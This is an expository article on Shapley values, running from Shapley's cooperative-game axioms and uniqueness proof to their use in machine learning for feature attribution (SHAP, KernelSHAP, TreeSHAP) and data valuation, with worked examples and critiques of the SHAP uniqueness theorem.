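# Shapley values for attributing model predictions to features and training data

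## The Shapley value and how a model becomes a game

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing what a group earns among its members. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 in cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can achieve together. Economists have since applied it to markets, and political scientists to voting. Machine-learning researchers use it to divide a model's prediction among its input features, and to divide a trained model's performance among its training examples. It appeals to them in both cases because it is provably the only rule that satisfies a short list of fairness conditions.

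### The problem of dividing a group's earnings

A cooperative game consists of a set of players, $N$, and a value function, $v$, that assigns a number to every subset of players, including the empty set and $N$ itself. Each subset is called a coalition, and $v(S)$ is the worth of coalition $S$, the payoff its members could secure by themselves. This description leaves out moves, timing and bargaining. As Serrano explains in *Cooperative Games* (2007), the theory is about what each player should receive, given the payoffs each coalition can secure.

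Describing each coalition by a single number, $v(S)$, is a strong simplification. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, listed the assumptions behind it. Players measure payoff on a common scale and can transfer it among themselves like money. Outsiders can carry out their worst threats against a coalition with almost no loss to themselves, since otherwise $v(S)$ would be too pessimistic. He thought many economic situations meet these conditions, at least roughly.

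The full group earns $v(N)$, and the problem is how to split it. According to Serrano, Shapley wanted a unique, fair division that took the worth of every coalition into account. Another leading solution, the core, does not always give a unique division. It is the set of divisions that no coalition could improve on by leaving. Suppose three voters share a prize of 1, and any two of them can take it by majority vote. Under any split, some pair receives less than 1 in total and would do better by taking the prize, so the core is empty. Shapley's rule gives each voter 1/3.

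### The formula

Let the players enter a room one at a time, in random order. A player's marginal contribution is the change in $v$ when that player joins those already in the room. The Shapley value of player $i$ is the marginal contribution of $i$ averaged over all orders:

$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of players, $\pi$ runs over the $n!$ possible orders, and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of players who come before $i$ in $\pi$. Shapley described the result in 1967 as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

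Many orders put the same set of players ahead of $i$, and grouping those orders gives a second form of the same quantity:

$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=0}^{n-1}\frac{1}{\binom{n-1}{s}}\sum_{|S|=s,\; i\notin S}\left[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

Here $s$ is the number of players already in the room when $i$ arrives, and $\binom{n-1}{s}$ is the number of coalitions of that size that $i$ could join. Player $i$ is equally likely to arrive in any position, so each coalition size from 0 to $n-1$ gets a total weight of $1/n$, split equally among the coalitions of that size. With ten players, the empty coalition has a weight of 1/10, while each of the 126 coalitions of five that $i$ could join has a weight of 1/1260.

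Averaging over orders avoids the double counting that can occur when each player is simply paid what the full group would lose without them. In one of Shapley's models, a landlord owns a cornfield and peasants own only their labour. Suppose every peasant adds the same amount to the crop. Removing any one peasant loses that amount, so the peasants' losses add up to the whole crop. Removing the landlord also loses the whole crop, so paying everyone their loss would take two crops. With averaging, the landlord is equally likely to arrive at any position and on average finds half the peasants already there, so the landlord's share is half the crop. The peasants split the other half.

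### The glove game, order by order

The standard small example also appears in Shapley's 1967 paper. Player 1 owns a left glove, and players 2 and 3 each own a right glove. A pair is worth 1 and unpaired gloves are worth nothing, so $v$ equals 1 for the coalitions {1,2}, {1,3} and {1,2,3}, and 0 for all others. Three players can arrive in six orders.

| Order of arrival | Player 1 adds | Player 2 adds | Player 3 adds |
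|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Player 1 completes a pair in every order except the two that begin with player 1. Players 2 and 3 each complete a pair only when they arrive second, right after player 1. The owner of the scarce glove gets a larger share as the market gets more lopsided. A single left-glove owner who faces eight right-glove owners gets 0.889, and each of the eight gets 0.014. In a competitive market the price of the abundant glove would fall to zero, but the Shapley value still gives its owners something, which Shapley read as credit for their bargaining power.

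### Four axioms and one rule

Nothing so far shows that averaging over orders is better than some other scheme. Shapley's argument for it starts from conditions that a rule of division should meet in every game. The usual modern list has four:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to what the full coalition earns over and above the empty one, $\sum_i \phi_i(v) = v(N) - v(\emptyset)$.
- Symmetry: two players who make the same marginal contribution to every coalition that contains neither of them get equal shares.
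- Dummy: a player who never changes $v$ gets zero.
- Additivity: if a game $v+w$ is the sum of two games, each player's share in it is the sum of that player's shares in $v$ and in $w$.

Machine-learning papers often call efficiency "completeness" or "local accuracy", and call additivity "linearity" once it also covers multiplying a game by a constant. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) separates two axioms that much of the literature calls "dummy". The weaker one is the axiom above, also known as the null-player axiom. The stronger one gives a player who adds the same amount to every coalition exactly that amount. Game theorists also tend to assume $v(\emptyset)=0$. This is harmless because, as *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) points out, subtracting $v(\emptyset)$ from the worth of every coalition leaves all marginal contributions unchanged.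 In machine learning the empty coalition usually has nonzero worth, so it is safer to write the term explicitly.

One of Serrano's examples illustrates the symmetry and dummy axioms. A parliament has 100 seats and needs 51 votes to pass a law. Two parties hold 46 seats each, one holds 5, and three hold a single seat each. A one-seat party can never turn a losing coalition into a winning one, so all three get zero. The party with 5 seats can do so by joining either of the large parties, and its marginal contributions are identical to theirs. The three larger parties therefore each get 1/3 of the power, despite the gap in seats.

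Shapley proved that the average over orders is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms on every game. Half of the proof is checking that this average satisfies the axioms, which is quick. In any single order, the first player moves the total from $v(\emptyset)$ to some number, each later player moves it on from there, and the last brings it to $v(N)$. The marginal contributions therefore add up to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$ in every order, so the players' averages add up to the same amount. The other three axioms follow directly from the formula.

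The other half of the proof shows that no other rule satisfies the axioms. Narahari (2012) gives the full argument in *The Shapley Value*. It relies on a simple kind of game called the unanimity game. For a non-empty coalition $T$, the game $u_T(S)$ is 1 if $S$ contains all of $T$ and 0 otherwise. The axioms determine every player's share in this game. Players outside $T$ never change a coalition's value, so they get zero. Players inside $T$ are interchangeable, so they get equal shares, and efficiency makes those shares add up to 1, so each gets $1/|T|$. If the prize is $c$ instead of 1, each gets $c/|T|$, even when $c$ is negative.

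Every game with $v(\emptyset)=0$ is a sum of such games in exactly one way:

$$v = \sum_{T\neq\emptyset} c_T\,u_T, \qquad c_T = v(T) - \sum_{\emptyset\neq R\subsetneq T} c_R$$

The coefficient $c_T$ is the surplus that $T$ creates beyond what the smaller coalitions within it already account for. We can find the coefficients by starting with single players and working upwards. There are $2^n-1$ unanimity games, one for each non-empty coalition, which matches the number of values needed to specify a game. The shares in each piece are fixed, so by additivity the shares in the sum are fixed too, and any rule that satisfies the axioms must give player $i$ the amount $\sum_{T\ni i} c_T/|T|$.

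We can test this on the glove game, which equals $u_{\{1,2\}} + u_{\{1,3\}} - u_{\{1,2,3\}}$. Each possible pair is worth 1, and the last term subtracts 1 when all three players are present, because three gloves make only one pair. Player 1 belongs to all three terms and gets $1/2 + 1/2 - 1/3 = 2/3$. Player 2 belongs to the first and last terms and gets $1/2 - 1/3 = 1/6$, as in the table.

This proof relies heavily on additivity, which is also the hardest axiom to defend on grounds of fairness. Serrano gives it the least normative content of the four and calls it a mathematical property that keeps the calculation simple. H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that one can replace both additivity and dummy with the requirement that a player with the same marginal contributions in two games gets the same share in both. Together with efficiency and symmetry, this again leaves only the Shapley value.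 Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that the axioms need to hold only on the games that one can build by adding and subtracting the subgames of $v$, which are versions of the original game restricted to some of its players. This helps an analyst who cares about only one game, because the original proof seems to need the axioms to hold on every conceivable game.

Another objection to efficiency is that it matters only if there is something to divide. In *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, Dubey, Neyman and Weber note that some users of such values want to describe the prospects of holding a certain position in a game, and that efficiency is a less natural requirement for this purpose than for fair division. They showed that dropping efficiency leaves the semivalues, which are weighted averages of marginal contributions that satisfy the other Shapley axioms but need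 not add up to the total. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) explains that symmetry forces a coalition's weight to depend only on its size. The Shapley value is one semivalue. Another is the Banzhaf value, which weights all coalitions equally. In the glove game, it gives player 1 a value of 3/4 and the other two players 1/4 each, for a sum of 5/4, although the game's total value is 1.

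### Two games in machine learning

To use any of this on a model, someone has to decide who the players are and what the payoff is.

In the first translation, the players are the model's input features, and the payoff is the model's output for one input, such as the risk score a bank's model assigns to an applicant. Each feature receives a number, called a feature attribution, that is meant to measure how much it contributed to that prediction. Efficiency means that the attributions add up to the difference between this prediction and the worth of the empty coalition, which is typically an average or reference prediction. The best-known version is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a framework and software package from 2017 with its own uniqueness theorem.

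In the second translation, the players are training examples. The worth of a coalition is the performance of a model trained on those examples alone, usually its accuracy on separate validation data. Researchers call this value function the utility, and each example's resulting share its Data Shapley value. Suppose a training set has one photograph of a cat and two of dogs, and a classifier beats guessing only when trained on photographs of both animals. If that improvement counts as 1, the cat photograph has the same role as the left glove in the glove game, so it gets 2/3 of the credit and each dog photograph gets 1/6.

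Absence has a fairly clear meaning in the second game: the analyst leaves the example out and trains the model again. Retraining can take a lot of computation, and the analyst still has to choose a learning algorithm, a performance measure and a validation set, but there is a procedure for calculating every coalition's worth.

Features are different because an explanation of a single prediction concerns one finished model $f$, which normally expects a value for every feature. The input $x$ determines the worth of the full coalition, $v(N)=f(x)$. It doesn't determine the worth of {income, age} when the model also takes debt and postcode, because those two inputs still have to be filled in somehow. Statisticians who first used the Shapley value on predictors could avoid this difficulty because they were analysing regressions and could fit a new one for every subset of predictors. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian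 and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, trace that use back to the 1980s; in those analyses, $v(S)$ is the share of variance that a regression on the predictors in $S$ explains.

The literature offers three main rules, with $x_S$ for the values of the present features and $\bar{S}$ for the set of absent ones:

- A baseline value function fills the empty slots with the values from one fixed reference input $b$, so that $v(S) = f(x_S, b_{\bar{S}})$.
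- An interventional value function, which many papers call marginal, draws the absent features at random without regard to the values of the present ones and averages the model's outputs: $v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})]$.
- A conditional value function, also called observational, draws the absent features from their distribution given the present ones and averages the outputs: $v(S) = E[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S]$.

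Some authors use "baseline" more widely, for any reference input or distribution of inputs that supplies the missing values.

### Same model, same input, different shares

A made-up fraud detector shows how much the rule matters. Its inputs are three yes-or-no features of a card payment: whether the card is abroad, whether the amount is large, and whether the hour is odd. It outputs 1 (an alarm) if the card is abroad and at least one of the other two features is present, and 0 otherwise. The payment to explain has all three features, so the output is 1. In the bank's records, half of the payments are foreign and large, and the other half are domestic and small. Half of the payments happen at odd hours, independently of the other two features.

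The value of the coalition that contains only "abroad" depends on how the other two features are filled in. If the baseline is a small domestic payment at an ordinary hour, both are "no", so there is no alarm and the coalition is worth 0. Under the interventional rule, the amount and the hour come from a randomly chosen record. At least one of them is "yes" with probability 3/4, so the coalition is worth 3/4. Under the conditional rule, the payment must also be large, because every foreign payment in the records is large. The alarm is then certain, and the coalition is worth 1. Repeating this for all eight coalitions gives the following shares.

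| Rule for absent features | Total to divide | Abroad | Large amount | Odd hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Interventional | 1/2 | 5/12 | 1/24 | 1/24 |
| Conditional | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

The baseline row is the glove game again, with "abroad" as the left glove. If the baseline is instead a small domestic payment at an odd hour, the hour feature is "yes" whether or not it belongs to the coalition, so "abroad" gets the whole 1. The interventional row depends partly on the model's outputs for small foreign payments, which never occur in the records. Such inputs are off the data manifold, the region of input space that contains realistic data. The conditional row uses only inputs on the manifold, but it gives a large amount as much credit as being abroad, because in these records each can be inferred from the other.

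One can easily switch between these games without noticing. Kumar and colleagues point out that the original SHAP paper defined $v$ by the conditional rule, but its sampling algorithm, KernelSHAP, draws the absent features independently of the present ones, so it in effect estimates an interventional game.

Each row of the table gives the correct Shapley values for its own game, and all of them satisfy efficiency, symmetry, dummy and additivity. The theorem determines the division for a given $v$ but does not determine $v$ itself, and the main disagreement in the field is about which $v$ to choose.

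## The case that the axioms single out one sound explanation

The strongest argument for Shapley attributions assumes that the value function is settled and concerns only how to divide the total. Suppose someone wants to explain a prediction with one number per feature. It seems reasonable to ask that the numbers add up to the prediction, that a feature that plays no part gets zero, and that a feature's number never falls when the model relies on it more. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, argues that only Shapley values meet these demands. If so, any method that gives different numbers must violate at least one of them.

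### Splitting the variance that a regression explains

The $R^2$ of a linear regression is the fraction of the outcome's variance that the predictors explain together. People who commission regressions often want $R^2$ split among the predictors. This is easy when the predictors are uncorrelated, because each one adds the same amount to $R^2$ regardless of when it enters the regression. Correlated predictors carry overlapping information, so the first one to enter gets the credit for the overlap.

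William Kruskal wrote in 1987 that entering predictors one by one was fairly acceptable if they had a relevant, known order. When they had none, he suggested averaging over all orders. Lindeman, Merenda and Gold had already proposed such an average in 1980, according to *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* (Grömping, 2007). Kruskal made the idea known, though he mainly recommended a variant whose shares don't add up to $R^2$. Other researchers reinvented the additive version as "hierarchical partitioning" and within "dominance analysis". Lipovetsky and Conklin reached it again in 2001 by treating the predictors as players in a game and applying the Shapley value.

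Suppose two predictors each have variance 1, their correlation is 0.5, and the outcome depends only on the second, with a coefficient of 1. The first predictor explains a variance of 0.25 on its own and adds nothing after the second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.125. The second gets the remaining 0.875 of the total explained variance of 1.

Some statisticians think the first predictor should get a share of zero, since its coefficient is zero. Barry Feldman designed a rival scheme that does this by weighting the orders according to the data. Grömping agrees with a share of zero if the only goal is prediction. But the first predictor may be a cause of the second, which in turn drives the outcome, and a share of zero would then hide a real influence. A regression can't distinguish this case from the reverse, in which the second predictor causes the first. Grömping sees the equal weighting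 of orders as a precaution for analysts who don't know which is true.

### From whole datasets to single predictions

$R^2$ measures how well a model fits a whole dataset, but a loan applicant wants to know about one decision. In 2009, Erik Štrumbelj, Igor Kononenko and a colleague applied the Shapley value to single predictions. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) reports that this first version retrained the model on every subset of the features, which for 20 features means more than a million models.

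In their later papers, from 2010 and 2014, Štrumbelj and Kononenko used a single trained model. They simulated a missing feature by averaging the model's output over random values for that feature, and they sampled subsets of features instead of evaluating them all. Each feature's contribution was its share of the difference between the model's actual and expected outputs. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) credit this work with bringing black-box explanation into the Shapley tradition before SHAP.

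Anupam Datta, Shayak Sen and Yair Zick reached nearly the same calculation in 2016 while working on transparency. Their framework, Quantitative Input Influence, measures how much an output changes when an analyst intervenes on an input or a group of inputs. Sarpong and Commey value it for separating the question about influence from the method that estimates the answer. Two groups had independently settled on Shapley values for single predictions, but neither had shown that users of quite different methods should switch.

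### One form of explanation, three properties

Lundberg and Lee supplied that argument by treating an explanation as a small model in its own right. It takes a list $z'$ of zeros and ones, one for each of $M$ features, where 1 means that the feature is present:

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i z'_i$$

A mapping, $h_x$, turns each list back into an input for the original model $f$. In a text, for example, a 1 could keep a word and a 0 could delete it. The worth of a coalition is $f$'s output on the corresponding input, so the choice of $h_x$ determines the value function.

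Six existing methods produce explanations of this form. Three already used Shapley's formula: the regression values of Lipovetsky and Conklin, Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling method, and Quantitative Input Influence. The other three came from elsewhere in machine learning. LIME fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs on altered copies of the input. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation pass credit backwards through a neural network. Lundberg and Lee then asked for three properties:

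- Local accuracy: the explanation reproduces the prediction, $f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i$ when all features are present. With $\phi_0$ as the worth of the empty coalition, this is Shapley's efficiency axiom.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input under explanation gets zero. This is mostly bookkeeping, and all six methods satisfy it. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, gave the same name to a stronger condition, that a feature which never changes the value function gets zero. That is the dummy axiom.
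- Consistency: if a change of model raises a feature's marginal contribution to some coalitions and lowers it to none, the feature's attribution must not fall. This replaces additivity.

Consistency comes from game theory, where Young (1985) called it monotonicity in *Monotonic Solutions of Cooperative Games*. It implies that a feature with equal marginal contributions in two models receives equal attributions, a condition that can replace additivity and dummy. This follows because each model's contributions are at least as large as the other's, so neither attribution can be lower than the other.

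According to Lundberg and Lee's theorem, the Shapley values are the only additive explanation with all three properties for a given mapping $h_x$. Symmetry is not one of the three. Lundberg and Lee knew that Young's proof used it, but claimed that it was redundant in their setting.

### The complaint against LIME and DeepLIFT

The theorem let Lundberg and Lee criticise methods without finding an example where each went wrong. If a method has the additive form and its numbers differ from the Shapley values, it must fail one of the three properties. All six methods satisfy missingness, so any that differ from the Shapley values must fail local accuracy or consistency.

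LIME computes its coefficients by weighted regression. It runs the model on copies of the input with some features switched off, gives more weight to copies near the original, and fits a line with a penalty for complexity. Its designers chose the weights and the penalty by judgement. The fitted line can miss the prediction it is supposed to explain, because it doesn't have to pass through any particular point. For example, if a model outputs 1 when two features are both present and 0 otherwise, an ordinary regression on the four possible combinations gives each feature 1/2 and a constant of −1/4. The explanation then predicts 3/4 when both features are present, although the model outputs 1. Lundberg and Lee found the one set of weights that makes this kind of regression return the Shapley values, and KernelSHAP is based on those weights.

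DeepLIFT compares an input with a reference input and divides the difference between the two outputs among the input's features, so it satisfies local accuracy. Lundberg and Lee concluded that it must violate consistency wherever its attributions differ from the Shapley values. They saw this as a reason to replace its hand-made rules for passing credit through a network with rules derived from Shapley values.

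### Why auditors want shares that add up

Local accuracy is attractive in an audit because the features' shares account for the whole gap between an applicant's score and the average. If a bank reports that income lowered an applicant's risk score by 12 points and debt raised it by 30, the auditor can check that these and the other shares add up to that gap. All the shares are in the units of the model's output, so they are comparable even when one feature is in dollars and another in years.

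Consistency matters when a model changes, and *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that popular software for decision trees lacked it. The paper used two small trees that predict from fever and cough. Suppose the first tree outputs 80 for a patient with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else, and splits on fever before cough. The second tree gives the same outputs plus 10 for every patient with a cough, and splits on cough first. Patients are spread evenly over the four combinations of symptoms, and the prediction to explain is for a patient with both. One standard method, due to Ando Saabas, follows the patient's path down the tree and credits each feature with the change in average output at its split.

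| Method | Cough, first tree | Cough, second tree | Fever, first tree | Fever, second tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saabas | 40 | 25 | 20 | 40 |
| Shapley | 30 | 35 | 30 | 30 |

The second model relies more on cough, yet the Saabas method cuts cough's credit from 40 to 25. Someone using these numbers to check whether an update made the model more dependent on cough would reach the wrong conclusion. Cough's Shapley value rises by 5, and fever's stays the same. Lundberg and Lee found the same kind of reversal in two standard measures of a feature's importance over a whole dataset. Young had made a similar case for monotonicity in dividing costs, where the underlying game often changes.

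Lundberg and colleagues extended the approach to debugging by dividing a model's error among its features. Their model used 2,185 features to predict how long hospital procedures would take, with data from 147,000 procedures. They trained it on one year of records and simulated its use over the next three. Two-thirds of the way through the data, they deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but the share of error assigned to the room 6 feature shifted clearly at that point.

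The same charts also revealed two problems the team had not planted. A spike in the share for general anaesthesia led the team to a temporary configuration fault in the electronic records. The feature for atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, at first reduced the error and later increased it, because new technology and staffing had changed how long the related procedures took. These are good examples of what additive shares can do, but the team compared the charts only with a chart of total error. A chart of the average error in each room might also have caught the swap.

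Having every share in the same units also makes it easier to group similar cases. Lundberg and Lee clustered 518 participants in an Alzheimer's study by their attributions in a model that predicted a cognitive score from 200 gene-expression features. Clusters based on Shapley values explained more of the variation in the score than those based on Saabas values, while clusters based on the raw features did no better than random ones.

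### Asking people to share out the credit

Lundberg and Lee also argued that a good explanation of a simple model should match how people who understand the model explain it. For *A Unified Approach*, they recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and gave them two problems.

In the first problem, 30 people read about a sickness score that was 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. They had to divide a score of 2 between the two symptoms. In the second problem, 52 people read about three men who together earned money based on the best score any of them got on a set of questions. The men got 5, 4 and 0 questions right, so they earned $5, which participants had to divide among them.

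With zero as the starting point, the Shapley values are 1 and 1 in the first problem. In the second they are $3, $2 and $0. The first two men each get half of the $4 that either could have earned, and the best scorer also gets the last dollar. Lundberg and Lee reported that people's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. They compared the methods with the most common answer in each group, and their charts don't show how many people gave it.

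In the more systematic 2019 study, 33 English speakers in the United States explained the sickness scores that four simple models gave, with three patients per model. Fever and cough each added 2 points, and headache never counted. Three of the models also added a 6-point bonus for certain combinations of fever and cough. Participants could enter any numbers. The Shapley-based methods matched the consensus answer in all 12 cases, while the Saabas method differed from it in several.

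The 12 out of 12 result is weaker support for the full theory than it seems. One patient in each set had only a headache and a score of zero, so there was nothing to divide. Another had a cough and a headache, and since headache never affects the score, cough should get all of it. The third had all three symptoms, and fever and cough play identical roles in every model, so they should split the score equally. When the baseline is a healthy patient, any rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and dummy gives these answers. In the sickness problem from 2017, efficiency and symmetry alone force a split of 1 and 1. Those three axioms fail to determine the answer only in the problem about the three men. The experiments therefore mostly support conditions that many rules share, including symmetry, which Lundberg and Lee's theorem leaves out.

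### Crediting features in a fixed order

Sundararajan and Najmi showed in an appendix that the theorem fails without symmetry. Their model multiplies three features, $f(x) = x_1 x_2 x_3$, and the input to explain is $(1,1,1)$. Each feature is independently 1 with a small probability $\epsilon$ and 0 otherwise. The features are interchangeable, so each Shapley value is close to 1/3.

If we add the features in the fixed order $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$, the expected output rises from $\epsilon^3$ to $\epsilon^2$, then $\epsilon$, then 1. Each feature gets its marginal contribution in that order, so as $\epsilon$ shrinks, the first two get almost nothing and the last gets almost everything.

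This rule has all three properties. The contributions along a single order add up to the total, so the rule satisfies local accuracy. A feature that never changes the output gets zero, so the rule satisfies missingness, even in the stronger form from 2019. It also satisfies consistency because each feature's share is one of its marginal contributions, so the share can't fall if none of those contributions falls. By the same reasoning, any weighted average over orders has these properties too, as long as the weights don't depend on the model. There are infinitely many such rules, and the Shapley value is the one that weights all orders equally.

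The Saabas method is inconsistent because it takes its order from the tree, and that order can change when the model does. Lundberg and colleagues instead blamed its use of a single order rather than an average over all orders. But in the fever and cough example, always adding fever first gives cough 40 in the first tree and 45 in the second, so cough's credit rises as it should even with a single order.

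### What Young's theorem restores

Young's own uniqueness result includes symmetry alongside efficiency and monotonicity, so putting symmetry back into Lundberg and Lee's list repairs their theorem.

The proof uses symmetry in two places. Like Shapley's own proof, it starts by expressing the game as a sum of unanimity games, each of which pays a fixed prize once all of a certain set of players is present. If there are no terms, every coalition is worth zero, so symmetry and efficiency give everyone zero. The other cases follow by induction on the number of terms. If a player is missing from at least one term, deleting all the terms without that player leaves the player's marginal contributions unchanged. By monotonicity, the player's share is also unchanged, and it is already determined because the smaller game has fewer terms. The remaining players appear in every term. They are interchangeable,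 so by symmetry and efficiency they split the remainder equally.

In Sundararajan and Najmi's example with a baseline of zero, the game consists of one term that contains all three features. No feature is absent from that term, so monotonicity does not determine any part of the division, which depends entirely on symmetry.

How much this matters depends on whether an analyst has a reason to treat features unequally. Equal treatment is a natural default when nobody knows anything about the features except how the model uses them. Kruskal wanted to average over orders only when the predictors had no relevant order of their own. Someone who knows that a patient's age influences blood pressure, but not the reverse, may want to credit age first. The fixed-order rule looks much less absurd in that case than it does for three interchangeable features.

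With symmetry restored as an axiom, a rival method that departs from the Shapley values may violate symmetry instead of local accuracy or consistency. LIME satisfies symmetry if its weights depend only on how many features are switched off and its penalty treats all features alike. In that case, if it departs from the Shapley values, it must still violate local accuracy or consistency. DeepLIFT is harder to judge because it works through a network layer by layer.

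Sundararajan and Najmi showed that Deep SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's own method for applying Shapley values one layer at a time, can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. Suppose a network computes the product of three features by multiplying $x_1$ and $x_2$ and then multiplying the result by $x_3$. With a baseline of zero, Deep SHAP splits the credit equally between $x_3$ and the intermediate product, and then splits the intermediate product's half equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$. The three features therefore get 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If the network multiplies $x_2$ and $x_3$ first, they get 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Both divisions violate symmetry, even though each step used Shapley values. The uniqueness result covers the exact values for the whole model and does not automatically extend to approximations.

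In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey still state the theorem incompletely, with local accuracy, missingness and consistency but without symmetry. They do make explicit that the result assumes a fixed value function, which is the subject of Sundararajan and Najmi's larger objection. When symmetry is included, the explanation is still unique for a given value function.

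## How Shapley explanations are computed

With 10 features there are 1,024 coalitions to evaluate, and with 30 there are about a billion. Under the interventional rule, each coalition requires many runs of the model, because $v(S)$ is an average over background records, the rows of data that supply values for the absent features. With 100 background records, an exact explanation of one prediction from 30 features would take about 107 billion runs of the model. Analysts therefore either estimate the values from a sample of coalitions or use the model's internal structure to shorten the calculation. Some of these shortcuts also change the value function, so their results are not the Shapley values of the one the analyst chose.

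### Sampling orders

The simplest estimation method follows the definition directly. It starts with a random order of the features and a random background record. It replaces the record's values with the input's values one feature at a time, in that order, and runs the model after each replacement. Each change in the output is one marginal contribution. Averaging each feature's contributions over many repetitions gives the estimate. One pass through $n$ features takes $n+1$ runs and gives one contribution per feature. Štrumbelj and Kononenko sampled separately for each feature, which takes about twice as many runs.

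The error of an estimate from sampled orders shrinks with the square root of the number of orders. In the glove game, the owner of the left glove contributes 1 in two-thirds of the orders and 0 in the rest. A sample of 100 orders estimates the owner's share of 2/3 with a standard error of about 0.05, and a sample of 10,000 reduces the standard error to about 0.005.

Sampling is often good enough for one prediction but slow for a whole dataset. In a 2019 paper, Lundberg and colleagues estimated that precise sampling for a kidney-disease dataset with 333 features would take almost two days of processor time for ordinary attributions and more than three years for values for pairs of features.

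### KernelSHAP: Shapley values from a regression

KernelSHAP, introduced in the original SHAP paper, fits a linear model that predicts $v(S)$ from which features are present. With $d$ features, coalition $S$ gets the weight

$$w(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

For $d=4$, the weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 for coalitions of one, two and three features. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty and full coalitions, so the regression must fit those two exactly. This guarantees efficiency. If the regression includes every coalition, its coefficients are the exact Shapley values.

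The glove game illustrates this. With three players, each of the six coalitions other than the empty and full ones has a weight of 1/3. Let player 1's share be $a$, so that players 2 and 3 get $(1-a)/2$ each. The squared errors over the six coalitions add up to $a^2 + 2(1-a)^2$, which is smallest at $a = 2/3$.

In practice, KernelSHAP runs the regression on a sample of coalitions, and each model run helps estimate all the shares at once. Lundberg and Lee compared it with order sampling on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used only 3 of 100. KernelSHAP needed fewer model runs for the same accuracy, especially with a penalty that pushes small coefficients to zero. Such a penalty is well suited to the second tree, where 97 features should get exactly zero.

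KernelSHAP draws the absent features independently of the present ones, although Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the conditional rule. They justified this by assuming that the features are independent, which makes the two rules agree but is rarely true of real data. In the fraud example, more samples would bring KernelSHAP's estimates closer to the interventional shares, which give the odd hour 1/24, rather than the conditional shares, which give it zero.

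Drawing absent features "independently" can mean taking them all from one background record or drawing each from a separate record. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example with the model $x_1 x_2$ and data in which half the records are (0,0) and half are (1,1). The average output is 1/2 over whole records but 1/4 when each feature is drawn separately. For the input (1,1), the Shapley values therefore sum to 1/2 in the first case and 3/4 in the second.

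If the model is also linear, no sampling is necessary, because a feature's interventional share is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) write in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* that the interventional rule now dominates both recent research and the most popular software. Later sections cover whether it is the right rule.

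### TreeSHAP: all coalitions in one pass

Decision trees allow a much faster calculation. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced TreeSHAP, which works on single trees and on models that sum the outputs of many trees. To find a coalition's worth $v(S)$ for one tree, TreeSHAP starts at the top. At a split on a present feature, it follows the input's branch. At a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the proportion of training records that went that way. $v(S)$ is the weighted average of the values at the leaves it reaches.

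Doing this separately for each coalition would take time proportional to $TL2^M$, where $T$ is the number of trees, $L$ the largest number of leaves in a tree and $M$ the number of features. TreeSHAP reduces this to $TLD^2$, where $D$ is the maximum depth. Only the features on the path to a leaf affect how much weight reaches it, so the algorithm can ignore the others at that leaf. The Shapley formula also weights coalitions of the same size equally, so the algorithm can keep one running total per size instead of one per coalition. It updates these totals at every split as it moves down the tree. At the leaf, it removes each feature on the path from the totals in turn to compute that feature's contribution. Because Shapley values are additive, it can then sum the contributions over all leaves and trees.

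The tree from the previous section outputs 80 for a patient with fever and cough and 0 for everyone else, and patients are spread evenly over the four combinations of symptoms. Only the leaf worth 80 contributes to the Shapley values. For a patient with both symptoms, that leaf has a weight of 1 when both are in the coalition, and the weight halves for each symptom that is absent. Adding fever raises the weight from 1/4 to 1/2 if cough is absent, and from 1/2 to 1 if cough is present. The average increase is 3/8, so fever's Shapley value is 3/8 of 80, or 30.

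Lundberg, Erion and Lee reported that TreeSHAP took 0.08 seconds to explain a prediction from a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 input features. TreeSHAP has no sampling error, so two runs always give the same result.

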